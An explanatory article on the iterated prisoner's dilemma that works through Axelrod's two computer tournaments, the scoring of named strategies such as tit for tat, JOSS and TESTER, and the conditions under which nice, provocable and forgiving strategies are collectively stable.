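# Niceness, provocability, forgiveness and generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

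## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the strategies compared

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated, or repeated, version, the same two players play round after round and remember earlier moves, so they can reward or punish them. Economists, biologists, psychologists and political scientists use the repeated game as a model of cooperation between parties when no authority enforces their promises. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the game. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), he explained the results by a few properties of the submitted programs, including niceness, provocability and forgiveness. Generosity is a later refinement of forgiveness.

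The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story that gave the game its name. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each leniency for confessing. Each suspect is better off confessing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Staying silent is the cooperative move because the suspects are cooperating with each other, not with the prosecutor.

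### One round

Both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Axelrod's tournaments used the following payoffs, with the row player's points first in each cell.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | R = 3, R = 3 | S = 0, T = 5 |
| **Row player defects** | T = 5, S = 0 | P = 1, P = 1 |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, and P is the punishment for mutual defection. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector receives T, the temptation to defect, and the cooperator receives S, the "sucker's payoff".

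If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection scores higher either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The same is true for the column player, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Neither can do better by changing only their own move, which makes mutual defection a Nash equilibrium.

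The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, T > R > P > S. Defecting is better against a cooperator because T exceeds R, and better against a defector because P exceeds S. But R exceeds P, so both players are worse off when they both defect than when they both cooperate.

Most writers on the repeated game add the condition 2R > T + S, which means that two players earn more by cooperating every round than by alternating who defects and who cooperates. With the standard payoffs, players who take turns this way average 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation. If T is raised to 7, the average from taking turns becomes 3.5, and steady cooperation is no longer the best the pair can do. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated large evolving populations whose strategies could react to the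 last two rounds. The populations settled on full cooperation in games that meet the condition and on taking turns in prisoner's dilemmas that break it.

### Many rounds, and the problem of the last one

When the game is repeated, a player who defects and takes 5 points now may lose points later, because the other player can respond. In Axelrod's version of the game, players can influence each other only through their moves. They cannot make binding promises, leave the game, or alter each other's payoffs, and they learn about each other only from the moves.

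If both players know which round is the last, however, the prospect of retaliation no longer deters defection. In the last round of a ten-round game, there is no later round to influence, so the one-round argument applies and both defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they know that nothing they do then will affect round ten, and they defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction.

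Few people find the conclusion convincing as a description of behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the argument is more fragile than it looks. It requires each player to keep believing that the other will defect in the next round, even after a long run of cooperation that such a player would never have produced. If one player thinks there is even a small chance that the other follows a reciprocating rule, cooperating until near the end can be rational. Leaving the last round vague does not by itself solve the problem, because the induction can start from any upper limit on the number of rounds that both players know.

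The usual remedy is to let chance end the game. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability w, the continuation probability, so players never know in advance which round will be the last. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), which is two when w is 0.5 and ten when w is 0.9. A point due three rounds from now is worth w³ points today, because the players reach that round only with probability w³. Someone who earns 3 points in every round can expect a total of 3(1 + w + w² + …) = 3/(1 − w), or 30 points at w = 0.9. The same formula applies to a player who is sure of future rounds but values them less, and Axelrod uses w for both cases. When w is near 0, the game is almost a single round and defection scores best. As w rises, later rounds make up more of the expected total.

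### Strategies, tournaments and noise

A strategy is a rule for choosing the next move, whatever has happened so far. Axelrod also calls it a "decision rule". *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines it more formally as a mapping from each possible history of both players' moves to a probability of cooperating or defecting. The rule may be simple or elaborate, and it may include random choices. *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, in the documentation for the open-source strategy library Axelrod-Python, gives the example of cooperating until the other player defects three times in a row, then defecting forever.

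When w is high enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. Axelrod's proof uses two opponents. The best reply to a player who always defects is to defect from the start, while the best reply to one who cooperates until the other player defects, and then always defects, is never to defect. These replies require different first moves, but in round one a player has no history to tell the opponents apart.

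Researchers compare strategies by entering them in a round-robin tournament, in which each strategy plays a match against every other. In Axelrod's version, each strategy also plays against a copy of itself and a program that moves at random. Strategies are ranked by their average score over all matches, so a strategy's rank depends partly on the other entrants.

Noise is a small chance that a player's move is carried out, or seen by the other player, as its opposite. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, flipped each intended move with a probability of 0.01 in one of their runs, which comes to about four flipped moves between the two players in a 200-round match. After an error in execution, both players see the same wrong move, but after an error in perception they have different records of the round, and each may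 think the other defected first. In either case, a player who sees a defection cannot tell whether the other meant it. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, regard this as the central difficulty, because a player would like to pardon accidents and punish deliberate attacks.

### Writing a strategy as four numbers

Many of the strategies in this literature look back only one round. One round has four possible outcomes, so four probabilities of cooperating describe such a memory-one strategy. The usual order is CC, CD, DC, DD, with the player's own move first: CD means "I cooperated and the other defected". The standard cases, as Nowak lists them, are these:

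- Always cooperate is (1, 1, 1, 1), and always defect is (0, 0, 0, 0).
- Tit for tat (TFT) is (1, 0, 1, 0). It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.
- Generous tit for tat (GTFT) is (1, g, 1, g), with g above zero. It plays as TFT does, except that after a defection it still cooperates with probability g. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) sets g at 10 per cent; other authors choose other values.
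- Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, is (1, 0, 0, 1). It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0.

The first two numbers of TFT equal its last two because TFT ignores its own previous move. Such strategies are called reactive, and they can be described by just two numbers, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperates and the chance after the other player defects. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) therefore writes TFT as (1, 0). Two numbers can't describe win-stay, lose-shift, because its response also depends on its own previous move. After the other player defects, it defects if it had cooperated and cooperates if it had defected.

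The four numbers leave out the opening move, which Murase and Baek add as a fifth number at the front. The opening move distinguishes suspicious tit for tat, which defects in the first round, from TFT, which has the same four numbers. Every strategy listed above except always defect opens with cooperation.

Tit for two tats defects only when the other player has defected twice in a row, so it must remember two rounds. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* writes grim trigger as (1, 0, 0, 0). This version needs to remember only the previous round, because once grim trigger starts defecting, its own previous move is always D. The two descriptions differ when there is noise, because a player following the four numbers who defects by accident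 will keep defecting even if the other player has never defected.

### Nice, provocable, forgiving, generous

A strategy is *nice* if it is never the first to defect. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) still uses this definition. A strategy is *provocable* if it defects in response to an unprovoked defection. It is *forgiving* if, after punishing a defection, it returns to cooperation once the other player cooperates. It is *generous* if it sometimes cooperates immediately after the other player defects.

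A memory-one strategy's four cooperation probabilities show most of these properties. A nice strategy opens with C and has a first probability of 1, because every round is CC until somebody defects. Forgiveness is measured by the third probability, the chance of cooperating after a round in which the player defected and the other cooperated, which is 1 for TFT and 0 for grim trigger. Provocability and generosity both depend on the second probability, the chance of cooperating after a round in which the player cooperated and the other defected. GTFT punishes a first defection with probability 1 − g and lets it pass with probability g, so any increase in generosity reduces the probability of punishment by the same amount.

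| Strategy | Nice | Provocable | Forgiving | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Yes | No | Never punishes | Always |
| Always defect | No | No, defects regardless | No | No |
| TFT | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GTFT | Yes | With probability 1 − g | Yes | With probability g |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes | Yes | No, resumes only after DD | Only after DD |
| Tit for two tats | Yes | After two defections in a row | Yes | Toward a single defection |
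| Grim trigger | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Suspicious TFT | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Win-stay, lose-shift doesn't fit the scheme well. If it punishes a defection and the other player cooperates in that round, it scores 5 points, which counts as a win, so it defects again. It returns to cooperating only after both players defect in the same round. Some of the literature uses *lenient* for strategies, such as tit for two tats, that wait for more than one defection before retaliating.

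Authors define these terms differently. Axelrod informally describes forgiveness as a propensity to cooperate in the moves after the other player has defected, which includes generosity. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is narrower and excludes the move immediately after the defection. In a note, Axelrod distinguishes a "retaliatory" rule, which always responds to a defection immediately, from a "provocable" one, which may respond late or only with some probability. Knight and colleagues use "provocable" to mean ready to retaliate, and in this looser sense the two words are synonyms. Researchers who estimate these properties from records of play use rates instead of yes-or-no definitions, but they disagree on the formulas.

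"Nice" describes a player's conduct, not its motive. Grim trigger is nice even though it never forgives a defection. Someone who cooperates out of affection and someone who cooperates only from fear of reprisal are equally nice if neither defects first. Axelrod assumes that players pursue their own interests but does not require them to deliberate. His examples include bacteria, which can respond to what neighbouring organisms do.

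### Scoring a match

When TFT meets always defect for five rounds, the match goes like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT's move | C | D | D | D | D | |
| Always defect's move | D | D | D | D | D | |
| TFT's points | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| Always defect's points | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **9** |

Against always defect, TFT loses the first round and then matches its opponent point for point. But a tournament adds up scores from more than one match. If each strategy also plays a copy of itself, two TFT players cooperate throughout and earn 15 points each, while two unconditional defectors earn 5 each. TFT's total is then 4 + 15 = 19 and always defect's is 9 + 5 = 14, so TFT wins the tournament despite losing its match against always defect.

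If the match continues after each round with probability 0.9, instead of ending after five rounds, TFT averages 9 points against always defect, which averages 14. The gap is still 5 points because always defect outscores TFT only in the opening round, however long the match lasts. Against a copy of itself, TFT averages 30 points and always defect averages 10, so their expected totals across the two matches are 39 and 24.

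## Axelrod's two tournaments and the properties he drew from them

TFT outscores always defect in a tournament of just those two strategies because it earns so much against its own copy. Whether it would also do well among strategies that experts had written to score points depends on what the experts send in, so Axelrod asked experts to submit strategies. He had found little usable advice in the existing research, because most experimental subjects were new to the game and theorists tended to study variants with the dilemma removed. Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, offered the results of the first tournament as a "primer" on playing the game well.

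### The first tournament

Axelrod recruited mainly people who had published on game theory, and received fourteen entries from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology. The random program, RANDOM, cooperated or defected with equal probability. Each match lasted 200 rounds, and two players earned 600 points each if both always cooperated, or 200 each if both always defected. He ran the round robin five times to get steadier averages.

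TFT, the shortest of the fourteen programs, won with an average of 504 points a match. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted it. Axelrod found that niceness separated the high scorers from the low ones, while the entrants' disciplines and the length of their programs did not. The eight nice entries took the top eight places, averaging between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the others averaged 401. Axelrod counted a few programs as nice even though they defected at the very end, which they did because the entrants knew that a match lasted 200 rounds.

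Most of the gap comes from matches between nice entries. Each nice entry met eight nice opponents, including a copy of itself, and scored about 600 against each. GRAASKAMP, the best entry that was not nice, scored 597 against TFT but only 302 to 462 against the other seven nice entries. Nice entries did so well partly because more than half of their opponents were also nice.

The entries were also few and far from independent of one another. Axelrod had sent most entrants a description of a preliminary tournament in which TFT came second, and of a variant that TFT won. Many entrants started from TFT and tried to improve on it.

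### Two kingmakers and the case for forgiveness

The eight nice entries scored about the same against one another, so their order depended on how they did against the other seven programs. Axelrod found that two of these largely determined the order, and he called them kingmakers because they did so while doing poorly themselves. The more important was DOWNING, by the psychologist Leslie Downing, and the other appears from Axelrod's score table to be GRAASKAMP. The last column of the table below shows each average recalculated without the kingmakers.

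| Nice entry | Average | Against DOWNING | Against GRAASKAMP | Average without those two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 504 | 597 | 597 | 490 |
| TIDEMAN AND CHIERUZZI | 500 | 601 | 310 | 507 |
| NYDEGGER | 486 | 158 | 433 | 515 |
| GROFMAN | 482 | 309 | 376 | 503 |
| SHUBIK | 481 | 271 | 348 | 507 |
| STEIN AND RAPOPORT | 478 | 200 | 319 | 511 |
| FRIEDMAN | 473 | 207 | 307 | 507 |
| DAVIS | 472 | 194 | 307 | 506 |

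DOWNING keeps separate running estimates of how likely the other player is to cooperate after DOWNING cooperates and after DOWNING defects. In each round it makes the move that would earn the most points in the long run if both estimates were right. When the estimates are close together, the other player does not seem to be responding to DOWNING's moves, so DOWNING defects. It cooperates when cooperation gets a much better response than defection. Both estimates start at 0.5, so DOWNING always defects in the first two rounds.

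Against TFT, this bad start does little harm. TFT cooperates in round one and scores nothing, and both defect in round two. DOWNING has now seen its defection followed by one from TFT, so it tries cooperating in round three, while TFT is still punishing the defection of round two. Both cooperate from round four on. Each side scores 6 points in the first three rounds and 591 in the rest, for the total of 597 that Axelrod reports.

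FRIEDMAN is grim trigger, so it never cooperates again after round one. It scored 207 and DOWNING scored 202. Those totals fit a match in which DOWNING cooperated twice, FRIEDMAN defected both times, and DOWNING then defected to the end. FRIEDMAN scored 390 points less than TFT did against DOWNING because it did not return to cooperation when DOWNING cooperated.

Axelrod relied on evidence of this sort to credit forgiveness with much of the difference among the nice entries. He added that FRIEDMAN, the least forgiving of them, also scored lowest, although his table puts DAVIS a point and a half below it. NYDEGGER did badly against DOWNING for a different reason. It scored 158, less than it would have earned by defecting in every round, while DOWNING scored 398, so NYDEGGER must have gone on cooperating with a player that kept defecting. TFT did well against DOWNING because it punished defection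 at once and because it then stopped punishing.

Forgiveness lowered a rule's score against opponents that could not be induced to cooperate. RANDOM's moves do not depend on what the other player does. TFT copies them one round late, so all four outcomes are equally likely and TFT's expected score is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, or 450 a match. It actually scored 441. FRIEDMAN soon defects permanently, so its expected score is about (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points a round, or 600 a match. It actually scored 598. This difference is the main reason for the surprising result in the last column, where TFT has the lowest average of the eight nice entries. The evidence in favor of TFT's degree of forgiveness comes from only two opponents in this field.

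Different payoffs can also change the order in which the same entries finish. If P were 2 instead of 1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but long runs of mutual defection would lower scores much less. With the same moves as before, FRIEDMAN, which never forgives, would score 404 against DOWNING and TFT would score 598, a gap of 194 points instead of 390.

### TFT against JOSS

JOSS, by the Swiss mathematician Johann Joss, is TFT with a small change. It always defects after the other player defects, but after the other player cooperates it defects 10 per cent of the time. Axelrod printed one of its matches with TFT move by move:

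| Rounds | What happens | TFT's points | JOSS's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Both cooperate | 15 | 15 |
| 6–24 | They take turns defecting, starting with JOSS | 45 | 50 |
| 25–200 | Both defect | 176 | 176 |
| **Total** | | **236** | **241** |

In round six JOSS made one of its random defections. TFT defected in response in round seven, just as JOSS went back to cooperating. JOSS responded with a defection in round eight, and the two programs kept alternating defections. In round 25, when TFT was due to defect and JOSS to cooperate, JOSS made a second random defection, so both defected in the same round. Each program always defects after the other defects, so neither could cooperate again.

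The second stray defection did more damage than the first. Without it, the two would have kept taking turns defecting until round 200, and TFT would have finished with 500 points and JOSS with 505. But a second one was almost certain, because JOSS had a one-in-ten chance of defecting out of turn in every second round, making the average wait about twenty rounds. Over their five matches, TFT averaged 225 points and JOSS 230.

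Axelrod argues that a player has to think at least three steps ahead. First, a defection gains 2 points at once, since T is 5 and R is 3. Second, the other player may punish it. Many entrants had thought that far but missed the third step, in which their own program would treat the punishment as a fresh offence and retaliate, and so end up punishing itself through the other player.

### Three strategies that would have won

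Axelrod also tried out strategies that nobody had submitted, and three of them would have beaten TFT's 504 points in the same field. Tit for two tats would have averaged 532. Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program, so anyone could have won by submitting it. LOOK AHEAD, which borrows techniques from chess programs and had won the preliminary tournament, would have averaged 520. A version of DOWNING that starts with the more hopeful assumption that the other player will respond to its moves would have averaged 542, the highest of the three, compared with 391 for the original.

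Tit for two tats does much better than TFT against JOSS because it ignores an isolated defection, so no echo starts. JOSS defects in about one round in ten, and tit for two tats collects 3 points in most of the others, an average of roughly 2.7 a round, or 540 for the match. TFT scored 225 against JOSS. Axelrod concluded that even expert strategists had been too competitive and too pessimistic about their opponents, and had undervalued forgiveness.

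### The second tournament

Axelrod sent this analysis to everyone who wanted to enter a second tournament, and reported the results in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). He advertised in journals for users of small computers and invited the earlier entrants back. He received 62 entries from six countries, and the entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. Adding RANDOM brought the field to 63 programs.

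To keep players from defecting at the end, Axelrod announced that each round would have a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which makes the median match length 200 rounds. He drew five lengths beforehand (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and used them for every pair. The average was 151 rounds, so unbroken cooperation earned each player an average of 453 points per match.

Anyone could submit TFT to the second tournament, but only Rapoport did. It won again, with an average of 434.7 points, less than a point ahead of Danny Champion's entry. The code of the entries survives in a program that Axelrod (1996) describes in *TourExec-Doc*. When Knight and colleagues reran it 25,000 times, TFT came first in 63 per cent of the runs.

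Thirty-nine of the 62 entries were nice. All but one of the top fifteen were nice, and all but one of the bottom fifteen were not. The correlation between niceness and score was 0.58, which is substantial but accounts for only about a third of the variation in scores. Nice entries finished anywhere from first to 52nd. The strategies that would have won the first tournament were mediocre in this one. Tit for two tats, submitted by the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, came 24th. The revised DOWNING, entered by two people including Downing himself, came 38th and 40th.

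### TESTER, TRANQUILIZER and the need to retaliate

Some entrants had read the report on the first tournament and concluded that they should be nice and forgiving. Others concluded that if everyone else was going to be nice and forgiving, they could exploit them. David Gladstein's TESTER, an example of the second approach, defects in round one to see how the other player responds. If the other player ever defects, TESTER cooperates, which Axelrod calls an apology, and plays TFT from then on. Otherwise, it cooperates in rounds two and three and then defects in every second round. Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second* specifies that defections, not counting the opening move, must stay below half of all moves.

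| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TESTER's move against TFT | D | C | C | C | C | C |
| TFT's move | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| TESTER's move against tit for two tats | D | C | C | D | C | D |
| Tit for two tats' move | C | C | C | C | C | C |

Against TESTER, TFT defects once, in round two, and both players cooperate for the rest of the match. TFT averages 452 points, one less than it would earn if both players always cooperated. Tit for two tats never defects, because TESTER never defects twice in a row. From round four on, tit for two tats alternates between 3 points and 0, while TESTER alternates between 3 and 5. Tit for two tats averages 227 points, about half of TFT's score.

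The revised DOWNING also let TESTER exploit it, but for a different reason. TESTER cooperated slightly more than half the time after DOWNING cooperated, so DOWNING calculated that its best response was to keep cooperating. Because it never defected, it got no evidence that a single defection would have ended the exploitation. Against TESTER, it scored 224.6 points less than TFT did, exactly the same shortfall as tit for two tats.

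TRANQUILIZER, by Craig Feathers, is more patient. It cooperates for the first dozen or two dozen rounds if the other player does, then tries an unprovoked defection. If the other player doesn't retaliate, it defects more often. As long as TRANQUILIZER is averaging at least 2.25 points a round, it never defects twice in a row or more than a quarter of the time. A player who tolerated defections at that maximum rate would earn 2.25 points a round and TRANQUILIZER 3.5. It gained little against TFT, and TFT averaged 446 points.

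One bad match in 63 does little harm by itself. Losing 224.6 points to TESTER lowers tit for two tats' average by less than 4 points, and it finished 27 points behind TFT. The rest came from opponents that behaved in similar ways. Axelrod measured this with a regression, which predicts each program's tournament score, T, from its scores against only five of the others:

T = 120.0 + 0.202 S₆ + 0.198 S₃₀ + 0.110 S₃₅ + 0.072 S₄₆ + 0.086 S₂₇

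Each subscript is the opponent's finishing place, so S₄₆ is the score against TESTER and S₂₇ is the score against TRANQUILIZER. The formula accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in scores, so each of the five opponents can stand for a larger group. For tit for two tats, the TESTER term comes to 0.072 × 224.6, or about 16 of the missing 27 points, and the TRANQUILIZER term adds about 5. Tit for two tats did exactly as well as TFT against the other three.

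These results led Axelrod to add retaliation to niceness and forgiveness, though he admits that he has no precise definition of the "uncalled for" defections that should provoke it. The case for forgiveness survived the second tournament. Players did well against TESTER if they punished its first defection and then returned to cooperation. James Friedman, who had entered grim trigger in the first tournament, finished 52nd with an entry that scored 294 points less than TFT against TESTER, exactly what grim trigger would lose by ignoring TESTER's apology and defecting to the end.

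The exploiters themselves did not do well. TESTER and TRANQUILIZER each scored higher than TFT against fewer than a third of the programs. They gained points from easygoing opponents but lost them in long conflicts with provocable ones.

### Later generations and other fields

A third tournament would probably have attracted fewer copies of the unsuccessful programs and more of the successful ones. Axelrod simulated a long series of such tournaments using an idea from evolutionary biology. He gave every program an equal share of a population. In each generation, he multiplied each program's share by its average score against the current population, then scaled the shares to add up to one.

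If a population is split evenly between TFT and always defect, each program meets its own kind half the time. With a continuation probability of 0.9, TFT averages (30 + 9)/2 = 19.5 points and always defect averages (10 + 14)/2 = 12. TFT's share of the next generation is therefore 19.5/31.5, or 62 per cent. Because TFT now meets its own kind more often, its average rises to 22, while always defect's rises only to 12.5. After another generation, TFT has 74 per cent of the population.

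In Axelrod's simulation, the eleven lowest-ranked tournament programs had lost half their share of the population by the fifth generation, and the bottom third had nearly vanished by the fiftieth. TFT led from the start and was still growing faster than any other program after a thousand generations.

HARRINGTON was the only entry in the top fifteen that was not nice. It played a version of TFT until round 37, when it defected without provocation. After that it defected at random with increasing frequency, unless the other player answered one of these defections immediately. It finished eighth in the tournament, and its share of the simulated population grew for about two hundred generations. But its good scores came from weak programs. As those died out, HARRINGTON could no longer keep up with the nice programs, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct too.

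Axelrod calls this an ecological simulation because no new strategy enters it. If naive strategies had kept entering the population, HARRINGTON might have continued to find strategies it could exploit. The speed of the process depends on the size of the payoffs. Adding 10 points to every payoff would not change the dilemma or the tournament ranking, but scores would be proportionally closer together, so the shares would change more slowly.

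Axelrod also tested whether TFT would have won against a different mix of opponents. For each of the five representatives, he used the regression to calculate what would have happened if the group it stood for had been five times as large. He did the same for the part of the scores that the regression did not explain, which made six hypothetical tournaments. TFT won five of them.

TFT came second in the other hypothetical tournament, which enlarged the group represented by REVISED STATE TRANSITION, a program that estimates how its opponent responds to each outcome and then plays its best reply. The winner was Robert Leyland's entry, which had finished 49th in the real tournament. It starts cooperatively and then tests how much defection its opponent will tolerate. It scored 543 points against REVISED STATE TRANSITION, compared with TFT's 453. Multiplying those scores by 4 × 0.198 and adding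 them to the original averages gives 815 for Leyland's entry and 793 for TFT.

The six variants are a fair test of whether TFT's success in the second tournament depended on one group of opponents. They provide little evidence about how it would do in a field of other strategies, because they only reweight the submitted programs. Axelrod also reran the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misread the other's last move, and TFT won again. But when Knight and colleagues flipped 1 per cent of the moves in the second tournament, TFT fell below tenth place.

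### Axelrod's advice

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod turned these findings into four pieces of advice for anyone in a long-running prisoner's dilemma.

**Don't be envious.** TFT can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects first and never defects more often than the other player. It won both tournaments by getting good results for both sides. Axelrod had students play for several dozen rounds as if each point were worth a dollar, and told them that the other player's score should not matter to them. They compared scores anyway. Sooner or later one would defect to get ahead, the other would defect to avoid falling behind, and both did worse. He argues that players should instead compare their score with how well somebody else could have done in the same position against the same player. This advice assumes that players want points for their own sake. Axelrod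 acknowledges in a note that if they care only about the difference between their scores, the game becomes zero-sum and the best strategy is to always defect.

Axelrod advises players not to be the first to defect. Both tournaments support this more directly than any of his other advice, but he makes exceptions. If the players are unlikely to meet again, or if nobody in the population returns cooperation, he says it is better to defect at once. He also warns against starting with defection and cooperating only once the other player has shown goodwill. The opening defection tends to provoke retaliation, and the cautious player then has to find a way out of the conflict.

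**Reciprocate both cooperation and defection.** TFT returns one defection for each one it receives. Returning more risks escalation, while returning fewer invites exploitation. Tit for two tats, which is more forgiving, would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second. Axelrod did not claim to have found the ideal rate. Nobody had submitted programs that were only slightly more or less forgiving than TFT, and he thought the best level of forgiveness depended on whether endless feuds or exploiters were the greater danger. He recommended roughly one-for-one reciprocity because it had worked in a wide range of settings.

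Axelrod's advice **"Don't be too clever"** addressed several failures. Programs that calculated a best reply often treated the other player's behavior as fixed, even though that player was reacting to them. Grim trigger threatens the largest possible penalty, but it never resumes cooperation with players who would have backed down after a mild one. Other programs followed rules so intricate that opponents could not distinguish them from RANDOM, which gives opponents no reason to cooperate.

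TFT's *clarity* follows this last piece of advice. Keeping an opponent guessing helps in a zero-sum game such as chess, but in the prisoner's dilemma a player benefits when the other side can see that cooperation will bring cooperation and defection will bring defection. Axelrod thought that TFT gained from this because players expected to meet it, could easily recognise it, and could then see that they would gain nothing by exploiting it.

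The tournaments provide weaker evidence for clarity than for niceness. In the second tournament, short programs did no better on average than long ones, and Otto Borufsen's third-placed entry was 77 lines long. Most programs also didn't need to work out what TFT was doing, because every entrant had already read about its win in the first tournament. Axelrod grants that some of TFT's success may have come from rules designed with it in mind. A program has to cooperate with TFT to do well against it, which also raises TFT's score.

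## Niceness and provocability: when it is safe not to defect first

Axelrod's tournaments showed that nice strategies scored well against the programs people happened to submit. To find out whether a nice strategy could be safe against any opponent, he used a simpler model in which everyone in a large population plays the same strategy except one newcomer. The newcomer can invade if it scores more against the natives than the natives score against each other. A strategy is *collectively stable* if no newcomer can invade it or, equivalently, if it is a best reply to itself.

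### What niceness earns

Two nice players earn R in every round, which totals 30 points each at w = 0.9. No strategy can expect more against a copy of itself, because two copies have equal expected scores and together earn at most 2R points a round.

A nice player gives up points against a defector. A lone TFT player in a population of defectors scores 9 points a match, while the defectors score 10 against each other. Cooperating with a player who never cooperates only gives points away, so no newcomer can outscore the defectors, whatever the value of w. Always defect is therefore collectively stable in every prisoner's dilemma.

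The result changes if the newcomers arrive in a group and sometimes meet each other. Suppose that a share p of a TFT player's meetings are with other TFT players and the rest are with defectors. TFT does better than the defectors' 10 points if

30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, or 21p > 1.

TFT can invade once more than 1/21 of its meetings, about 5 per cent, are with other TFT players. Axelrod gives the example of a business school class whose graduates start reciprocating with other firms. They gain from it as long as at least about one deal in twenty is with a firm run by a classmate.

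With the standard payoffs, the required share is (1 − w)/(3 − w), which is 1/5 at w = 0.5 and about 1/580 for matches with a median length of 200 rounds. Axelrod gives one in a thousand for the second case, which is slightly too low by his own formula.

The calculation assumes that the newcomers are too rare to affect the defectors' scores and that they meet each other more often than they would by chance. Once the newcomers make up more than 1/17 of the population, they no longer need to cluster. With random meetings, TFT then averages at least 9 + 21/17 ≈ 10.2 points, and the defectors, who now earn 14 from each TFT player they meet, average no more than TFT does.

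TFT can invade with such a small cluster because it is provocable as well as nice. Unconditional cooperators would also earn 30 points from each other, but they would get nothing from the defectors, so more than a third of their meetings would have to be with each other (30p > 10). TFT earns only one point less from a defector than defectors earn from each other, because it stops cooperating after one round.

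Axelrod proved that a strategy can invade a population of unconditional defectors with the smallest possible cluster if it cooperates with a defector exactly once and always cooperates with its own kind from then on. Both TFT and grim trigger fit this description. Such a strategy does not have to be nice. It could defect for ten rounds before first cooperating, and the required share would be the same, because the delay reduces the loss and the gain from trying cooperation in equal proportion.

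If a nice strategy can keep out a single newcomer, it can keep out a group of any size, so defectors can't return by invading in clusters. The natives earn R a round from each other. A newcomer can't average more than that against the natives, because the strategy is stable, or against other newcomers, so its overall average can't exceed R.

### How much the future must matter

That protection requires the nice strategy to keep out a single newcomer, which unconditional cooperators cannot do. At w = 0.9, a defector takes 5 points from them in every round and scores 50, while they score 30 with each other. García and van Veelen use the same two strategies to explain why repetition alone does not protect cooperation, since players must also make their cooperation depend on what the other player does.

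TFT can keep newcomers out if w is high enough. Because TFT looks back only one round, a newcomer faces just two situations, one where TFT is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect. The best move in each situation is the same every time it comes up. So if a newcomer ever gains by defecting when TFT is about to cooperate, it should do so every time. TFT then defects in the next round, where the newcomer can either defect again, which leads to constant defection, or cooperate, which leads to defecting every other round. If neither pattern scores higher than steady cooperation, no other strategy can.

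A constant defector gets T once and P afterwards. TFT resists it if

T + wP/(1 − w) ≤ R/(1 − w), or w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

A player who alternates, starting with a defection, gets T and S in turn. TFT resists it if

(T + wS)/(1 − w²) ≤ R/(1 − w), or w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Each time the alternating player defects, it gains 2 points over mutual cooperation. In the next round it cooperates while TFT defects in return, so it loses 3 points, multiplied by w because that round may never come. Alternating therefore scores more than steady cooperation only if 2 is more than 3w. TFT must meet both conditions, so with the standard payoffs it is collectively stable when w is at least 2/3.

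| w | Always cooperating with TFT | Defecting every other round | Always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.21 | **5.25** |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | **5.95** | 5.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | **7.81** | 6.50 |
| 0.9 | **30.00** | 26.32 | 14.00 |

The payoffs determine which condition is harder to meet. If mutual defection gave each player 2.5 points instead of 1, TFT would resist constant defection only when w was at least 0.8, because a return to mutual defection would be a much weaker threat.

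No strategy that cooperates in the first round can be collectively stable when w is below 1/2, because even the harshest retaliation, defecting forever, does not cancel the other player's gain from one defection. Axelrod illustrates the effect of a falling w with a manufacturer on the edge of bankruptcy. Even its best customers begin to refuse payment and complain of faulty or late goods, because they do not expect to do business with it again.

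### Why the first defection must have consequences

Under Axelrod's Proposition 4, a nice strategy can be collectively stable only if the other player's first defection provokes it, meaning that the defection creates some chance that the strategy will defect in a later round. TFT meets this condition because it responds to every defection, but a nice strategy that ignores the first few does not.

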